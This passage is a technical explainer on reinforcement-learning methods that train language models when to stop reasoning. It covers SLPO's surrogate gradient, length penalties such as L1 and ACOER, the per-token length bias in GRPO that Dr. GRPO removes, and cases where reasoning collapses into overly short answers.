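This is ReasoNet's objective with each answer's probability of being right replaced by 1 or 0. Like ReasoNet's, it does not penalize extra computation, so stopping after 9 vectors counts as much as stopping after 4. It also requires up to 40 answers per problem, which is practical because the answers are short numbers.

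### Why hidden vectors need a surrogate

After the warm start, SLPO trains the model and the gate together with a policy gradient, which requires the log-probability of each action the model took. This is easy to compute for the decision to stop and the words of the answer, because both are sampled from known probabilities. A hidden vector, however, is normally a fixed function of the question and the earlier vectors, so training has no random choice to make more or less likely. Dropout makes the vectors vary between runs, but the probability of a particular vector has no convenient formula. A policy gradient could therefore train the decision to stop, but it could not directly reinforce the vectors that led to a good stop.

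SLPO fills this gap with an approximate probability, the surrogate, which it calculates at each step as follows:

1. The program runs the step four times from the same earlier vectors, with different random dropout each time.
2. It calculates the mean of the four results, μ, and their average variance per entry, σ², plus a small constant that stops the variance from reaching zero.
3. It treats the vector h that the model actually used as a draw from a normal distribution with this mean and variance. The log-density, for a vector with d entries, is −‖h − μ‖²/(2σ²) − (d/2) log(2πσ²).

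If the run received an above-average reward, training moves μ towards h, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar vectors. A below-average reward moves μ away from h.

The score for a run is the sum of the log-densities of its vectors, the log-probability of its answer and the log-probability of its stopping step. Training multiplies the gradient of this score by the advantage, which is the run's reward minus the average reward of seven other attempts at the same question, without dividing by the standard deviation. The gate therefore receives the ordinary policy gradient from the first section. The surrogate affects the gate only indirectly, by improving the vectors the gate takes as input.

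You et al. prove that the update is close to the true policy gradient if the surrogate's gradients are close to those of the real distribution, but they don't measure how close these gradients are. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) describes a way to avoid the approximation, by sampling each vector from a distribution that the model defines explicitly and ending the series with a stop token.

### What SLPO's gate did

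When answering new questions, the model turns dropout off and stops as soon as the gate's output reaches a threshold. These are the averages over three sets of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy, six vectors | Accuracy, SLPO | Mean vectors, SLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with COCONUT | 40.9% | 42.1% | 6.0 |
| GPT-2 with CODI | 47.6% | 47.7% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B with COCONUT | 22.3% | 25.0% | 7.6 |
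| Llama 3.2 1B with CODI | 54.6% | 55.0% | 5.8 |

SLPO saved almost no computation, and the second model nearly always ran to the maximum of twelve. This is unsurprising, because neither the reward nor the warm start penalized computation. On GSM8K alone, the most accurate model's score rose from 55.22% with six vectors to 55.27% with an average of 6.3, a difference of less than one question.

The gains were larger when the model made several attempts with dropout on. The share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts rose in all twelve combinations of model and test set, by up to 12 points. But SLPO's models had further training and could use twice as many vectors. Because You and colleagues did not run the same reinforcement learning with a fixed number of vectors, it is unclear whether learned stopping caused the gains.

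The gate tended to use more vectors on problems the model often got wrong. The correlation between a problem's failure rate and the number of vectors was 0.26 on the test questions, so failure rate accounts for about 7% of the variation in the number of vectors.

A model with few possible stopping points can be trained without sampling when to stop. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped model that answers questions about video and, during training, produces an answer at every depth. Its gate learns to maximize the exact expected reward over all depths, minus a small penalty per loop so that it favors the earlier of two correct answers. The gate's inputs are the model's confidence and how much its answers have just changed, and its gradients don't reach the rest of the model. This approach isn't practical for written reasoning, which can run to thousands of steps.

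### The same choice in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can stop at any token without a separate gate, because one of the tokens it can generate is a marker that ends the reasoning. The probability of generating that marker at position t, gₜ, corresponds to the gate's output, and the limit on the number of tokens corresponds to the maximum depth.

The log-probability of any other token splits into two parts:

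log(1 − gₜ) + log(probability of that token, given that the reasoning continues).

Reinforcing a piece of reasoning also reinforces every decision to continue it. If a model writes 4,000 tokens, a single reward applies to about 4,000 decisions about whether to stop. The tokens all have known probabilities, unlike hidden vectors, so a policy gradient needs no surrogate.

When a language model stops is harder to separate from how it words its reasoning than in a network with a stopping gate. The model can produce fewer tokens by ending sooner after it finds the answer, writing more tersely, or choosing a quicker method. A drop in length alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

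### Rewarding short right answers

Arora and Zanette's length penalty applies only to right answers:

reward = 1 − α × logistic((length − mean) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the right answers to the same question, so a long response to a hard question is not at a disadvantage. Wrong answers earn 0. With α = 0.1, a right answer of average length earns 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.97. Because α is below 1, a right answer of any length earns more than a wrong one.

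The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for only 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. With α = 0.1, its responses on the MATH benchmark shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell one point from about 93%. On AIME 2024, a harder test, α = 0.2 reduced the length from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points.

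Responses also became shorter without the penalty (α = 0), so the penalty caused only part of the reduction. Compared with that control, the model trained with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on easy GSM8K problems and 22% fewer on AIME. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model reasoned for more than a page, while the trained model answered within a few tokens.

### Reasoning to a requested length

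The weight α gives only indirect control over length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target in the prompt, such as an instruction to think for 1,000 tokens, and rewarded the model for meeting it. They trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. L1-Exact has to match the target n, and its reward is

(1 if right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − length|,

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. L1-Max treats the target as a limit. A right answer earns 0.5 + α(n − length), kept between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and finishing sooner earns more.

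The two versions offer something close to a fixed-depth control, because L1-Exact spends roughly the same number of tokens on every question while L1-Max can vary. With short targets, the averages over four mathematics benchmarks were:

| Version | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | 758 | 41.2% |
| L1-Max | 720 | 46.2% |

L1-Max was five points more accurate than L1-Exact and used slightly fewer tokens. But Aggarwal and Welleck made L1-Max by training L1-Exact for another 120 rounds, so the freedom to stop early may not explain the whole gap.

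L1-Exact scored about one point below a control model, and L1-Max matched it. The control was the original model trained with the same 4,000-token context but no length reward. Both L1 models did far better than budget forcing, a hand-made rule that cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than budget forcing, partly because the rule often interrupted the model in the middle of its reasoning.

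### What happens when the loss divides by length

Training can change the length of reasoning even without a length reward. GRPO's original loss divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this introduces a bias. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, the loss should penalize all their tokens equally. After the division, each token of a 100-token response gets −0.01 and each token of a 1,000-token response only −0.001. Long wrong responses are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, and the same division gives short correct responses the largest reward per token.

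The effect on stopping can be calculated for a model that ends its response with the same probability g after every token. For a response of n tokens, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the stopping logit is 1 − ng. The average length is 1/g, so this derivative averages zero, and an equal reward for every response leaves g unchanged on average. Dividing by n gives 1/n − g, whose average is positive because short responses raise the average of 1/n considerably. With g = 0.01, the average is about 0.037. Right answers with equal advantages then train the model to stop sooner, and wrong answers train it to continue, even if length had nothing to do with correctness.

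The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the two pushes would cancel on average if the model could not distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. To the extent that it can, it learns to write longer responses when it is getting a question wrong.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in five widely used programs for PPO, a related algorithm whose formula does not include it. They removed it from GRPO, along with the division by the standard deviation, and named the result Dr. GRPO. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the change left reasoning performance about the same but made wrong responses much shorter. With the original loss, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly levelled off. Some of the growth in length that researchers had taken for a sign of deeper reasoning was therefore an artefact of the loss.

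### When reasoning becomes too short

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, documented the opposite failure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and various length rewards for up to 1,200 steps, and tested it on 500 problems from MATH:

| Reward | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Length penalty on all answers, after 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 |
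| Length penalty on all answers, after 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short right answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short right answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 |

By the end of training, the penalty on all answers had shortened the model's reasoning by 90% and lowered its accuracy by 21 points, although it had looked successful for the first 400 steps.

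Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the division by the standard deviation. If every attempt at a question is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, so the shortest wrong answer gets a large positive advantage. The advantages do not shrink when the differences in length become trivial, which is the real problem. Lee and colleagues mistakenly write that the advantages can grow without limit as the lengths become similar. They are always +1 and −1 in a group of two, and they stay below 4 in a group of 16.

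They also report that even a tiny length weight on wrong answers leads to collapse. This result is harder to interpret because the published reward for those runs favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones, which contradicts their explanation. The plain penalty in the table does not have this problem.

Giving the length reward only to right answers removes the pressure to give up quickly, but the second run still collapsed. The same cancellation occurs when every answer in a group is right.

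Their own method, ACOER, also rewards brevity only when the answer is right. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average, and it changes the weight of the bonus during training. The weight rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% if accuracy has dropped by two points or more. ACOER cut the tokens by 62% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, or two questions. The loss was on the hardest problems, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. On the easiest, the model used 79% fewer tokens and was just as accurate.

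The evidence that ACOER prevents collapse is weaker. Lee and colleagues report one score for it, and the simple bonus also avoided collapse in one of its two runs. The adjustable weight cancels in any group where every answer is right, so it can restrain the model only on questions that get both right and wrong answers.

Other results also suggest that how training uses the penalty matters more than its exact form. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the crudest penalty, cutting responses off at a length limit, and shortened them by over 70% with better accuracy than earlier methods. They attribute earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimization. Among other changes, they normalized rewards over the whole batch instead of within each question's group.

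In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalized version scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The penalty in this comparison also applied to wrong answers, so such penalties do not always cause collapse.

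Longer reasoning still helped when Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question. The most common answer was right more often in the models that reasoned for longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. Individual answers had become more scattered around the most common one. A developer who uses the most common of many answers would therefore want the model to stop later than a developer who uses a single answer.
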